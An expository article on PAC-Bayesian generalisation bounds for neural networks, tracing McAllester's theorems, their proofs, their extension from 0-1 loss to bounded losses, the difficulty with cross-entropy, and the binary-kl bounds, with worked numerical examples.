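# PAC-Bayesian generalisation bounds for neural networks, and their extension beyond 0-1 loss

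## What a PAC-Bayesian bound says about a trained network

A PAC-Bayesian bound is an upper limit on a learned predictor's average error on new data. It holds with a stated probability, and anyone with the training data can compute it. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a phrase from the theory of learning that Leslie Valiant began in 1984. "Bayesian" refers to two probability distributions over predictors, a prior and a posterior, and the distance between them determines much of the bound's size. David McAllester proved the first such theorems in the late 1990s. Researchers have since applied them to neural networks and extended them from counting wrong labels to other measures of error, including those that networks minimise in training.

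A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Doing well on those examples doesn't guarantee that the network will do well on new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception image classifier on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. The network had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training image. With the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off, it correctly labelled all the training images and 85.75% of the test images. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% on the training images but scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same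 as guessing. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ inputs with $d$ coordinates each, which for CIFAR-10 means about 103,000 weights.

The training error was zero in both runs, but the error on new images was 14% in one and 90% in the other. A guarantee that distinguishes the two needs to use something besides training error. A PAC-Bayesian bound also uses a measure of how far the learned predictor is from a prior chosen before seeing the data.

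### Loss, risk and confidence

A loss scores a prediction against the correct answer, and lower is better. The risk $R(f)$ of a predictor $f$ is its average loss over the data distribution $D$, and the empirical risk $\hat R(f)$ is its average loss over the $m$ training examples. We cannot compute $R(f)$ because $D$ is unknown.

The basic theory assumes that all examples, including future ones, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) draws from $D$. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. It fails, for example, when a medical classifier is used at a hospital whose scanners differ from those that produced its training data.

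Even an i.i.d. sample can be unrepresentative by chance, so a useful bound cannot hold for every sample. A bound with confidence $1-\delta$ holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training sample. With $\delta = 0.05$, the bound fails for at most one training set in twenty on average.

Two losses matter most for classification. The 0-1 loss is 1 if the predicted label is wrong and 0 if it is right, so its average is the error rate. Cross-entropy, or log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a ten-class network predicts its most probable label on three images:

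| Probability of the correct label | Highest probability of a wrong label | 0-1 loss | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 1 | 6.91 |

The error rate is 2/3 and the average cross-entropy is 2.64, most of it from the third image. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as the probability of the correct label goes to zero.

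Users mostly care about the error rate, but networks train on cross-entropy. Gradient descent trains a network by nudging each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. If a nudge raises the second image's correct probability from 0.4 to 0.45, cross-entropy falls from 0.92 to 0.80, while the 0-1 loss stays at 1. Grosse points out in *Training a Classifier* that the gradient of the classification error is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to improve the weights. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) note in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that minimising 0-1 loss directly is also computationally hard.

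Substituting cross-entropy for 0-1 loss is reasonable because cross-entropy bounds the error rate. If a prediction is wrong, some other label got at least as much probability as the correct one, so the correct one got at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy on that example is at least $\ln 2$. The error rate is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$. Mao and colleagues prove a finer result about excess loss, meaning loss above the best achievable. If the set of predictors is rich enough to contain the best possible one, the excess error rate is at most the square root of twice the excess cross-entropy. An excess cross-entropy of 0.02 then allows an excess error rate of up to 0.2, so a good cross-entropy can still leave considerable doubt about the error rate.

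### The bound for a countable list of classifiers

The proof of the simplest PAC-Bayesian bound uses two standard tools. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives a step-by-step proof for a finite set of predictors.

Take a single classifier $f$, chosen before anyone looks at the data, and a loss with values in $[0,1]$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the exponential moment of the gap between risk and empirical risk, which is the average, over possible samples, of the exponential of a multiple of that gap. For any $t>0$,

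$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{tm(R(f)-\hat R(f))}\right]\le e^{mt^2/8}.$$

By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity exceeds $a$ with probability at most its average divided by $a$. The chance that the gap exceeds $s$ is therefore at most $e^{mt^2/8-mts}$. The best choice of $t$ is $4s$, and it gives

$$\Pr\left[R(f)>\hat R(f)+s\right]\le e^{-2ms^2}.$$

This formula is enough for a test set. With 10,000 held-out images and $\delta=0.05$, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most 0.012. But the formula does not cover a network evaluated on its own training data, because training selected that network for its low loss on those examples. A valid bound must hold for all the classifiers training might have returned.

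Suppose these form a countable list, and give each $f$ a weight $P(f)$ in advance, with the weights summing to at most 1. Now allow $f$ a failure probability of $\delta P(f)$. Setting $e^{-2ms^2}=\delta P(f)$ and solving for $s$ gives the margin that $f$ needs. The chance that any classifier on the list exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), and that sum is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $f$ on the list at once,

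$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, states this inequality first for error rates and then for any loss in $[0,1]$. The proof is the same because it uses the loss only in Hoeffding's inequality, whose only requirement on the loss is a bounded range.

McAllester reads $\ln 1/P(f)$ as a description length. If a code fixed in advance describes $f$ in $k$ bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then $P(f)=2^{-k}$ is a legitimate weight and $\ln 1/P(f)=k\ln 2$. With 50,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, the square-root term comes out as follows:

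| Description of the classifier | $\ln 1/P(f)$ | Added to the training error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 bits | 693 | 0.083 |
| 10,000 bits | 6,931 | 0.263 |
| 100,000 bits | 69,315 | 0.833 |
| 1,649,402 weights, 1 bit each | 1.14 million | 3.4 |
| 1,649,402 weights, 32 bits each | 36.6 million | 19.1 |

With 95% confidence, a classifier with a 1,000-bit description and 2% training error has a true error rate of at most 10.3%. For the Inception network, described with 32 bits per weight, the formula gives an upper bound of 19.1, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Raising the confidence level barely changes the bound. Going from 95% to 99.9% increases the maximum gap between the first classifier's true and training error from 8.34 to 8.37 percentage points.

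In the random-label experiment, the labels are purely random across ten classes, so every classifier has a true error rate of 0.9. The inequality then implies, with 95% confidence, that any network that fits all 50,000 random labels takes at least 117,000 bits to describe. A network that fits the true labels might have a much shorter description, and finding one would tighten the bound. If instead all $M$ classifiers on a finite list get the same weight $1/M$, the complexity term is $\ln M$ for each of them, and the inequality reduces to the textbook bound for finite classes.

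Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, stresses that the prior $P(f)$ need not have generated the right classifier, or even play a part in training. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false. However, the prior must be chosen before training. Otherwise, someone could give the finished network weight 1 and get a tiny bound, even for the network that memorised random labels.

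Researchers dispute how much this explains about deep learning. Wilson argues that bounds of this type formally account for the good performance of very large networks, through a soft preference for simple solutions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length depends on the encoding, so there is no encoding-free fact about which networks are simple, and they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of individual models to generalisation. The countable bound seems to support a position between these two. It assigns a number to each individual classifier, but only relative to a code fixed beforehand, and it works because at most $2^k$ classifiers can have weight $2^{-k}$ or more. The theorem is sound, but it leaves open why training on natural images should find networks that have short descriptions under a sensible code.

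### From one network to a distribution over networks

If we treat network weights as real numbers, a natural prior over them is a continuous density such as a Gaussian. Every single setting of the weights then has probability zero, so $\ln 1/P(f)$ and the bound are infinite for every network. One solution is to round the weights to finite precision and count bits. McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, does this for $d$ weights of $b$ bits each, which makes $\ln 1/P(f)$ equal to $bd\ln 2$, but considers the PAC-Bayesian treatment of exact weights generally preferable.

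That treatment starts from the fact that a region of weight space can have positive prior probability even though each point in it has none. The learner returns a distribution over networks instead of a single network. The prior $P$ is a distribution over predictors fixed without the data used to compute the bound. The posterior $Q$ is any distribution over predictors chosen after seeing those data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but the posterior here need not follow from Bayes' rule. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), practitioners usually obtain the posterior by optimising the bound itself. Guedj's *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (2019) adds that the prior need not express knowledge and can instead give higher probability to predictors with some desirable property, such as having few non-zero weights.

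The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior lies from the prior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(f)}{P(f)}\right],$$

with densities in place of probabilities when the weights are continuous. It is zero when $Q=P$ and positive otherwise. If $Q$ puts all its mass on one classifier from a countable list, the divergence equals $\ln 1/P(f)$, the old description length. Spreading $Q$ out makes it smaller. Suppose $2^{300}$ classifiers each have a 1,000-bit description and all fit the data about equally well. A posterior spread evenly over them costs only 700 bits, because it does not have to specify which one it means. McAllester's theorem puts $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ where $\ln 1/P(f)$ stood, with small extra terms.

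For networks, $P$ and $Q$ are usually Gaussian. With means $\mu_P,\mu_Q$, covariance matrices $\Sigma_P,\Sigma_Q$ and $d$ weights, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac12\left(\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_P^{-1}\Sigma_Q)-d+(\mu_Q-\mu_P)^{\top}\Sigma_P^{-1}(\mu_Q-\mu_P)+\ln\frac{\det\Sigma_P}{\det\Sigma_Q}\right).$$

If the weights are independent, the KL divergence is a sum with one term per weight. Take a prior with standard deviation 0.1 for each weight. If the posterior keeps that width and moves the mean by 0.01, the weight contributes 0.005. Across the Inception network's 1,649,402 weights the total is about 8,250, and the square-root term for 50,000 examples is about 0.29. If every mean moves by 0.1 instead, each weight contributes 0.5 and the square-root term grows to 2.9. Narrowing the posterior's standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 1.8 per weight even if no mean moves. As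 the width shrinks to zero the divergence goes to infinity, which is the original difficulty with single networks. A good bound therefore needs a wide posterior whose networks still fit the training data, which is possible only if the trained network tolerates substantial noise in its weights.

The guarantee applies to the Gibbs predictor, which draws fresh weights from $Q$ for each prediction and whose risk is the average of $R(f)$ over $Q$. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, call such a predictor a stochastic neural network. The ordinary network at the centre of $Q$ may do better or worse than this average, and the basic theorem does not bound its risk separately.

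### Vacuous and non-vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what one knows without training. For error rates, Dziugaite and Roy use a threshold of 1, which no error rate can exceed. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter threshold, the error rate of random guessing, which is $1-1/C$ for $C$ classes. On a ten-class problem this threshold is 0.9, so a bound of 0.95 is vacuous under it even though it is below 1.

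A bound can pass either test and still be loose. According to *Calibrating your confidence* (2026), the best such bounds for neural networks are still significantly weaker than estimates from an ordinary split into training and test data. Testing a network on 10,000 held-out labelled images will usually reveal more about its error rate than the bound does. Guedj notes that PAC-Bayesian bounds are attractive because they need no test data, which can be costly to collect and label.

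For cross-entropy the natural threshold is $\ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes, because a model that gives every class probability $1/C$ has this loss on every example. With ten classes the threshold is 2.30, so the three-image average of 2.64 above is worse than the uniform model's loss. For a language model that chooses among 50,000 next tokens (words or pieces of words), the threshold is 10.8, or 15.6 bits in base-2 logarithms.

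Getting below $\ln C$ is harder than getting below 1, because the argument that uses Hoeffding's inequality requires a loss with a finite range. A range of width $\Delta$ multiplies the square-root term by $\Delta$, which is infinite for cross-entropy. McAllester's tutorial suggests capping the loss at a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 6.9, the 1,000-bit classifier's margin rises from 0.083 to 0.58, which still leaves room for a bound below 2.30. However, the guarantee then covers the capped loss, which understates the loss on rare, confidently wrong predictions that exceed the maximum.

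## 1998 to 2003: McAllester's theorem and the losses it covers

McAllester's theorem grew out of David MacKay's conjecture in Bayesian statistics that models with high evidence tend to predict new data well. A model's evidence is the probability it gives to the training data, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. Shawe-Taylor, in *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, credits the first formal link between evidence and prediction to *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997).

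Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's bound concerns the version space, the set of all classifiers that make no mistakes on the training data. If every classifier gives definite labels, the training labels have probability 1 under a classifier in the version space and 0 under any other, so the evidence equals the prior probability of the version space. They bounded the error on new data using the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space, and the bound also depends on the number of dimensions. They worked in the "luckiness" framework, where the measure of complexity may depend on the training sample as well as on the classifier. They conceded that a Bayesian might call luckiness "just a complicated way of encoding a prior".

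McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, put the prior into the bound directly. Fix a prior $P$, look at the data, and choose any set $U$ of classifiers with positive prior probability. The learner then predicts with a random classifier from $U$, using the prior restricted to $U$ and rescaled to sum to 1. Call this distribution $P_U$, and write $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ for the averages of $R(f)$ and $\hat R(f)$ over a distribution $Q$. Herbrich and Graepel, in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*, restate the theorem for sets whose members all make zero training errors. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all such $U$ at once,

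$$R(P_U)\le\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)}+2\ln m+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+1}{m}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and $P(U)=e^{-500}$, the bound is 0.052. It depends on $U$ only through its prior probability $P(U)$. Since $\mathrm{KL}(P_U\|P) = \ln 1/P(U)$, the bound already contains the complexity term of the later theorem for posteriors of the form $P_U$.

Herbrich and Graepel used the result to study support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the training points. They considered a ball of classifiers around a linear classifier that fits the data, all of which also fit the data, and computed the ball's share of a uniform prior. Once all inputs have the same length, this share depends on the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. They therefore recommended rescaling inputs to equal length before training,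 and on two benchmark datasets this improved test error in almost all cases. The bound was loose, however. If the inputs have at least as many coordinates as there are training examples, it drops below 1 only for rescaled margins above about 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

### The theorem

The 1998 result covers only posteriors that are restricted copies of the prior, which excludes a Gaussian centred on trained weights. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended it to any posterior. The complexity term in the first version was roughly the average over $Q$ of $\sqrt{\ln(Q(f)/P(f))/2m}$, slightly different from the later KL term. Robert Schapire then suggested a change to the proof that leads directly to the KL divergence, and the 2003 journal version uses it.

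McAllester's 2003 theorem reads as follows. Take any loss with values in $[0,1]$ and any prior $P$, on a countable or a continuous set of predictors. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $m$ i.i.d. examples, for all distributions $Q$ at once,

$$R(Q)\le\hat R(Q)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln m+2}{2m-1}}.$$

Suppose $m=10{,}000$, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=500$, $\delta=0.05$ and the training loss is 0.02. The numerator is $500+3.0+9.2+2=514.2$ and the denominator is 19,999, so the square root is 0.160 and the bound is about 0.18. If the loss is 0-1 loss, a Gibbs predictor with 2% training error has, with 95% confidence, at most 18% error on new data. Other divergences, with the same training loss and confidence, give these bounds:

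| $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | Bound with 10,000 examples | Bound with 50,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.047 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 0.046 |
| 500 | 0.180 | 0.092 |
| 5,000 | 0.521 | 0.244 |
| 20,000 | 1.020 | 0.467 |

The first row gives the amount the theorem adds to the empirical loss when the posterior equals the prior. In the other rows, this amount depends almost entirely on the ratio of the divergence to the sample size, and the bound becomes vacuous once the divergence approaches twice the number of examples.

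The 2003 theorem is more general than the 1998 formula but can give a looser bound. For a set $U$ with zero training error and $P(U)=e^{-500}$, the 2003 theorem gives 0.160 and the 1998 formula gives 0.052, because the 2003 theorem has a square root where the 1998 formula simply divides by $m$. The binary-kl bounds of the following years closed most of this gap.

Because the bound holds for all $Q$ at once, a learner can try thousands of posteriors on the training data and report the smallest bound without lowering the confidence. McAllester notes that the guarantee also holds when the search is incomplete, so training needs to find only one good posterior, even if better ones exist.

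### The proof

Write $G(f)=|R(f)-\hat R(f)|$ for the gap between a predictor's risk and its empirical risk. The proof starts with a single predictor, fixed before anyone sees the data. Hoeffding's inequality, which McAllester calls the Chernoff bound, limits the chance of a large gap in either direction:

$$\Pr\left[G(f)\ge x\right]\le 2e^{-2mx^2}.$$

As with the countable bound, this is the one step that uses the range of the loss.

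The next step turns the tail bound into a bound on an exponential moment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(2m-1)G(f)^2}\right]\le 4m.$$

The worst case is a gap whose tail equals the limit $2e^{-2mx^2}$ everywhere, which corresponds to the density $8mx\,e^{-2mx^2}$. Multiplying this density by $e^{(2m-1)x^2}$ gives $8mx\,e^{-x^2}$, which integrates to $4m$ from zero to infinity. The exponent uses $2m-1$ because with $2m$ the two exponentials would cancel and the integral would be infinite.

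So far the predictor is fixed. Because the prior does not depend on the sample, we can average the last inequality over $f\sim P$ and swap the order of the two averages. The quantity $\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}[e^{(2m-1)G(f)^2}]$ then depends only on the sample, and its average over samples is at most $4m$. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[e^{(2m-1)G(f)^2}\right]\le\frac{4m}{\delta}.$$

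The learner cares about the gap under $Q$, while this inequality is about $P$. The change-of-measure inequality connects them. For any function $h$ on predictors and any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[h(f)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{f\sim P}\left[e^{h(f)}\right].$$

To prove it, rewrite the average on the right as an average over $Q$ by weighting each $f$ with $P(f)/Q(f)$. This can only lower the value, since $Q$ may leave out some of the predictors that $P$ includes. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithm. Hence

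$$\ln\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[e^{h}\right]\ge\ln\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\frac{P}{Q}e^{h}\right]\ge\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[h-\ln\frac{Q}{P}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{Q}[h]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P).$$

If $h$ is large only on predictors that are rare under the prior, a posterior can have a high average of $h$ only by concentrating on those predictors, which increases its KL divergence from the prior. McAllester proved the inequality by solving a constrained optimisation problem. Seeger (2002), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalisation Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, gave a much shorter proof of the whole theorem using convex duality, a correspondence between a convex function and its tangent lines.

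Now set $h(f)=(2m-1)G(f)^2$. On the samples where the Markov step holds, every $Q$ satisfies

$$(2m-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}\left[G(f)^2\right]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{4m}{\delta}.$$

A second use of Jensen's inequality finishes the proof. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so we can bound the average gap under $Q$ by dividing the right-hand side by $2m-1$ and taking the square root. The term $\ln 4m$ is about $\ln m+1.39$, and McAllester rounds the 1.39 up to 2.

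The proof uses probability only in the Markov step, which involves the prior but not the posterior. When the sample satisfies the Markov bound, the change of measure follows by algebra for every $Q$, including any chosen after seeing the data. This argument replaces the union bound used for a countable list of predictors, which has no counterpart when there are uncountably many.

*PAC-Bayes Unleashed* (Haddouche, Guedj and colleagues, 2021) starts from a general theorem in which any convex function of the empirical risk and the risk can replace the squared gap in this argument. Choosing $2m$ times the squared difference recovers a bound of McAllester's type. The general theorem doesn't restrict the loss, but it contains an exponential moment that has to be bounded separately before the result is usable.

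### Which losses the published theorem covers

McAllester's earliest inequality, in the form he recalls from the 1998 paper, bounds the error rate of concepts that map each input to 0 or 1. The theorem published in 2003 assumes only that the loss lies in $[0,1]$, and the paper mentions 0-1 loss as an example. Many accounts describe McAllester's bound as a result about 0-1 loss, which is true of the earliest inequality but not of the 2003 theorem.

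Some of the 2003 paper doesn't even apply to 0-1 loss. Two of its four theorems require the loss to vary continuously with the predictor's parameters, and McAllester points out that a two-valued loss cannot do this unless the parameters have no effect on the prediction. The example there is a regression problem, in which a polynomial predicts a number and the loss is a multiple of the absolute error, cut off at 1. (The paper prints "max" in the formula where the cut-off needs "min".)

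The extension from error rates to bounded losses probably predates 2003, and seems to have come with the first PAC-Bayesian papers or very soon after them. The 2003 paper credits the 1998 paper with the countable bound for both error rates and losses in $[0,1]$. It also notes how the 1999 theorem differed, and lists only the shape of the complexity term.

One likely source of the narrower reading is the 2003 abstract, which introduces the method as a way to predict "a class label" by sampling a classifier. A reader who sees only the abstract would reasonably conclude that the theorem is about classification.

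Early restatements also narrowed the theorem. In *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers* (2001), Langford, Seeger and Megiddo stated the 1999 theorem with error rates on both sides "for simplicity", but noted that it holds for "arbitrary binary loss functions". This class is wider than 0-1 loss but narrower than all losses with values in $[0,1]$. Binary losses were enough for their purpose, which was a guarantee for a weighted vote of many classifiers. McAllester's theorem covers one random classifier at a time, so they drew $N$ classifiers from $Q$, averaged their votes, and applied the theorem to that average. Their loss was 1 whenever the average's lead for the correct label was at most $\theta/2$, for a chosen threshold $\theta$. This loss can be 1 even when the predicted label is right, so they were already applying the theorem beyond 0-1 loss in 2001.

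Textbook-style derivations reinforced the habit of restricting McAllester's bound to 0-1 loss. In *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, Laviolette bounds the exponential moment by summing the binomial probabilities of $0,1,\dots,m$ training errors, which requires each example to count as exactly one error or none. He then presents McAllester's bound as another special case in the same classification setting, so readers who learn it this way see it with a restriction that comes from the neighbouring proof. Maurer's 2004 note showed that the restriction is unnecessary in that proof too.

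Haddouche and colleagues write that PAC-Bayes bounds were "originally meant for binary classification problems". This fairly describes the bounds' first uses, since Herbrich and Graepel, Seeger, and Langford and colleagues all studied classifiers, but the theorem's hypotheses do not require binary classification. In 2003, rescaling already gave a valid PAC-Bayesian bound for a capped cross-entropy. With the same cap of 6.9 as before and the worked example's divergence of 500, the margin is $6.9\times0.160=1.11$, so a ten-class Gibbs predictor with an average capped training loss below 1.19 would have had a bound under the uniform model's 2.30. Researchers still had to make such bounds tight, compute them for real networks, and remove the cap, so those steps count as later advances.

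### Why cross-entropy falls outside

The introduction to McAllester's 2003 paper motivates averaging over models with an example from speech recognition. Engineers combine language models that look back two words, one word or none, because the combination has a lower cross-entropy on newspaper text. The paper's theorem does not cover cross-entropy, which is unbounded. Ten years later, McAllester wrote in a tutorial that "PAC-Bayesian bounds apply only to bounded loss functions."

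The first step of the proof fails when the loss is unbounded, as cross-entropy is. Suppose a network's cross-entropy is practically zero on all images except one rare kind, which makes up one image in 100,000 and has a loss of $L$. A training set of 10,000 images contains none of the rare kind with probability 0.905, and then the training loss is practically zero while the risk is $L/100{,}000$. This gap is negligible if $L$ is at most 1, but it is 1 if $L=100{,}000$. Hoeffding's inequality for losses in $[0,1]$ would have put the probability of such a gap at no more than $2e^{-20{,}000}$. For any sample size and any gap, some choice of rarity and $L$ produces that gap more than half the time, so no tail bound that depends only on $m$ and $x$ can hold for every distribution of the data.

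The proof averages the exponential moment over the prior, so it has to cover untrained networks as well. A Gaussian prior gives positive probability to arbitrarily large weights, which can produce arbitrarily confident mistakes. Some of these networks can have a loss of 100,000, which means giving the correct label a probability of $e^{-100{,}000}$, even though a sensible network would never do this. The bound therefore needs a limit on the loss that is fixed in advance and applies to every network the prior can generate. The maximum loss observed for one trained network doesn't provide such a limit.

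McAllester's proof can fail even without rare, catastrophic losses. Suppose the probability that a model gives to the correct answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Its cross-entropy then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the training average converges to 1 as the sample grows. Yet the moment $\mathbb{E}[e^{(2m-1)G^2}]$ is infinite for every $m$, because the chance that the training average exceeds $x$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-mx}$, while the factor $e^{(2m-1)G^2}$ grows much faster. The proof fails partly because the squared gap is also large when the training loss is far above the risk, which does no harm to an upper bound on risk. The exponential moment of the one-sided gap $R-\hat R$ is finite in this example, and bounds published from 2015 on replace the maximum loss with assumptions about moments of this kind.

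There were guarantees for log loss by 2003, though of a different kind. McAllester reviews results by Catoni and by Yang for a countable list of probability models $f_1,f_2,\dots$ and an unknown true distribution $g$. They combine the models into a weighted mixture $h$, and show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(g\|h)\right]\le\min_i\left(\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f_i)}}{m}+\mathrm{KL}(g\|f_i)\right).$$

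Here $\mathrm{KL}(g\|h)$ is the amount by which the mixture's average log loss exceeds the lowest achievable, so the bound covers unbounded cross-entropy. It holds on average over training samples, with no stated confidence for the sample at hand. Its right-hand side contains the unknown $g$, so nobody can compute it from data. It is also vacuous for continuous sets of models, including networks with real-valued weights. McAllester's theorem has none of these three limitations, but it requires a bounded loss.

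### The posterior that minimises the bound

The right-hand side of McAllester's theorem is computable for any $Q$, so it is natural to look for the $Q$ that makes it smallest. McAllester shows that, for a finite set of predictors, the optimum is a Gibbs posterior, which reweights the prior according to training loss:

$$Q_\beta(f)=\frac{1}{Z}P(f)\,e^{-\beta\hat R(f)}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1, and $\beta\ge0$ sets the weight on the training loss. At $\beta=0$ the posterior equals the prior, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training loss.

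The form follows from calculus. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one predictor to another must leave the bound unchanged. Moving probability to $f$ changes the average training loss in proportion to $\hat R(f)$, and changes the square-root term in proportion to $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))+1$. These two effects must add up to the same number for every $f$, so $\ln(Q(f)/P(f))$ must be a constant minus a multiple of $\hat R(f)$. Working out the multiple gives

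$$\beta=2\sqrt{(2m-1)\left(\mathrm{KL}(Q_\beta\|P)+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln m+2\right)}.$$

If the posterior in the worked example is optimal, $\beta$ is about 6,400. Each extra mistake on 10,000 training images then raises $\hat R(f)$ by 0.0001 and multiplies the classifier's weight by $e^{-0.64}$, or about 0.53.

Gibbs posteriors were already familiar from online learning, where an algorithm predicts one example at a time and reweights a pool of experts after each mistake. McAllester points out that those algorithms need a suitable $\beta$ before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayesian theorem holds for all posteriors simultaneously, so the learner can tune $\beta$ on the training set. But $\beta$ appears on both sides of the equation above, so several values may solve it, and some may be only local minima of the bound.

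The 2013 tutorial uses a related bound in which the KL divergence appears without a square root, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ fixed in advance. The optimum is again a Gibbs posterior, now with $\beta=m/(\lambda L_{\max})$, where $L_{\max}$ is the maximum loss. Finding $\beta$ no longer requires solving an equation, but $\beta$ now depends on the cap on the loss. With $\lambda$ held fixed, doubling the cap halves $\beta$, so the posterior stays closer to the prior. McAllester considers a cap useful because a learner that minimises an uncapped loss tends to be overly sensitive to a few outliers.

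A much simpler posterior does almost as well. Suppose the loss varies continuously with the parameters, and let $p(l)$ be the prior's density at training loss $l$, which measures how common predictors with that training loss are. McAllester picks the value $l^*$ that minimises

$$l+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{p(l)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\ln m+2}{2m-1}}$$

and takes the prior restricted to predictors with training loss between $l^*$ and $l^*+1/m$. No posterior has a bound below the minimum of this expression. Under mild conditions on $p$, the restricted prior exceeds that minimum by at most $1/m$ plus the effect of one more $\ln m$ under the square root. With 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$, $l^*=0.02$ and $\ln 1/p(l^*)=500$, the best conceivable bound is 0.1803 and the restricted prior achieves at most 0.1819.

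The near-optimal posterior therefore has the same form as in the 1998 theorem, the prior restricted to a subset of predictors and rescaled to sum to 1. Reweighting predictors within the subset hardly affects the bound, which is limited by the total prior probability of the predictors that fit well. If a prior gives all networks with training loss below one half a total probability of $e^{-20{,}000}$, then with 10,000 examples no posterior brings McAllester's bound below one half.

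## 2001 to 2009: tighter bounds for every bounded loss

McAllester's 2003 theorem adds the same amount to a training loss of 0.02 as to one of 0.5. With 0-1 loss, the number of errors on $m$ examples behaves like the number of heads in $m$ flips of a coin with bias $R$, the true error rate, so the measured error rate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R(1-R)/m}$. With 10,000 examples, that is 0.005 at $R=0.5$ but only 0.0014 at $R=0.02$. Hoeffding's inequality, in the form McAllester used, assumes the worst-case spread at every error rate, so the bound is looser than necessary when the training error is low.

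The remedy was to measure the gap between risk and empirical risk differently. The binary kl is the KL divergence between two coin flips with biases $q$ and $p$:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p)=(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\ln\frac qp.$$

It gives more weight to a gap near 0 or 1 than to the same gap in the middle: the step from 0.02 to 0.10 counts as 0.051, and the step from 0.42 to 0.50 as only 0.013.

### The first proof and its coin flips

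John Langford and Matthias Seeger proved the first PAC-Bayesian bound of this form in a technical report of 2001, separate from their paper with Megiddo on votes. Seeger (2002), in the technical report *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, states it for 0-1 loss with a simpler proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{m+1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

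The proof has the same skeleton as McAllester's, and only the exponential moment is new. Fix a classifier with error rate $R$. It makes exactly $k$ errors with probability $\binom mk R^k(1-R)^{m-k}$, and in that case

$$e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(k/m\|R)}=\left(\frac{k/m}{R}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-k/m}{1-R}\right)^{m-k}.$$

Multiplying the two makes $R$ cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{m\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat R\|R)}\right]=\sum_{k=0}^{m}\binom mk\left(\frac km\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac km\right)^{m-k}.$$

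Each term is the chance of exactly $k$ heads in $m$ flips of a coin with bias $k/m$, so it is at most 1, and the sum is at most $m+1$. The rest of the proof uses Markov's inequality, the change of measure and Jensen's inequality as before.

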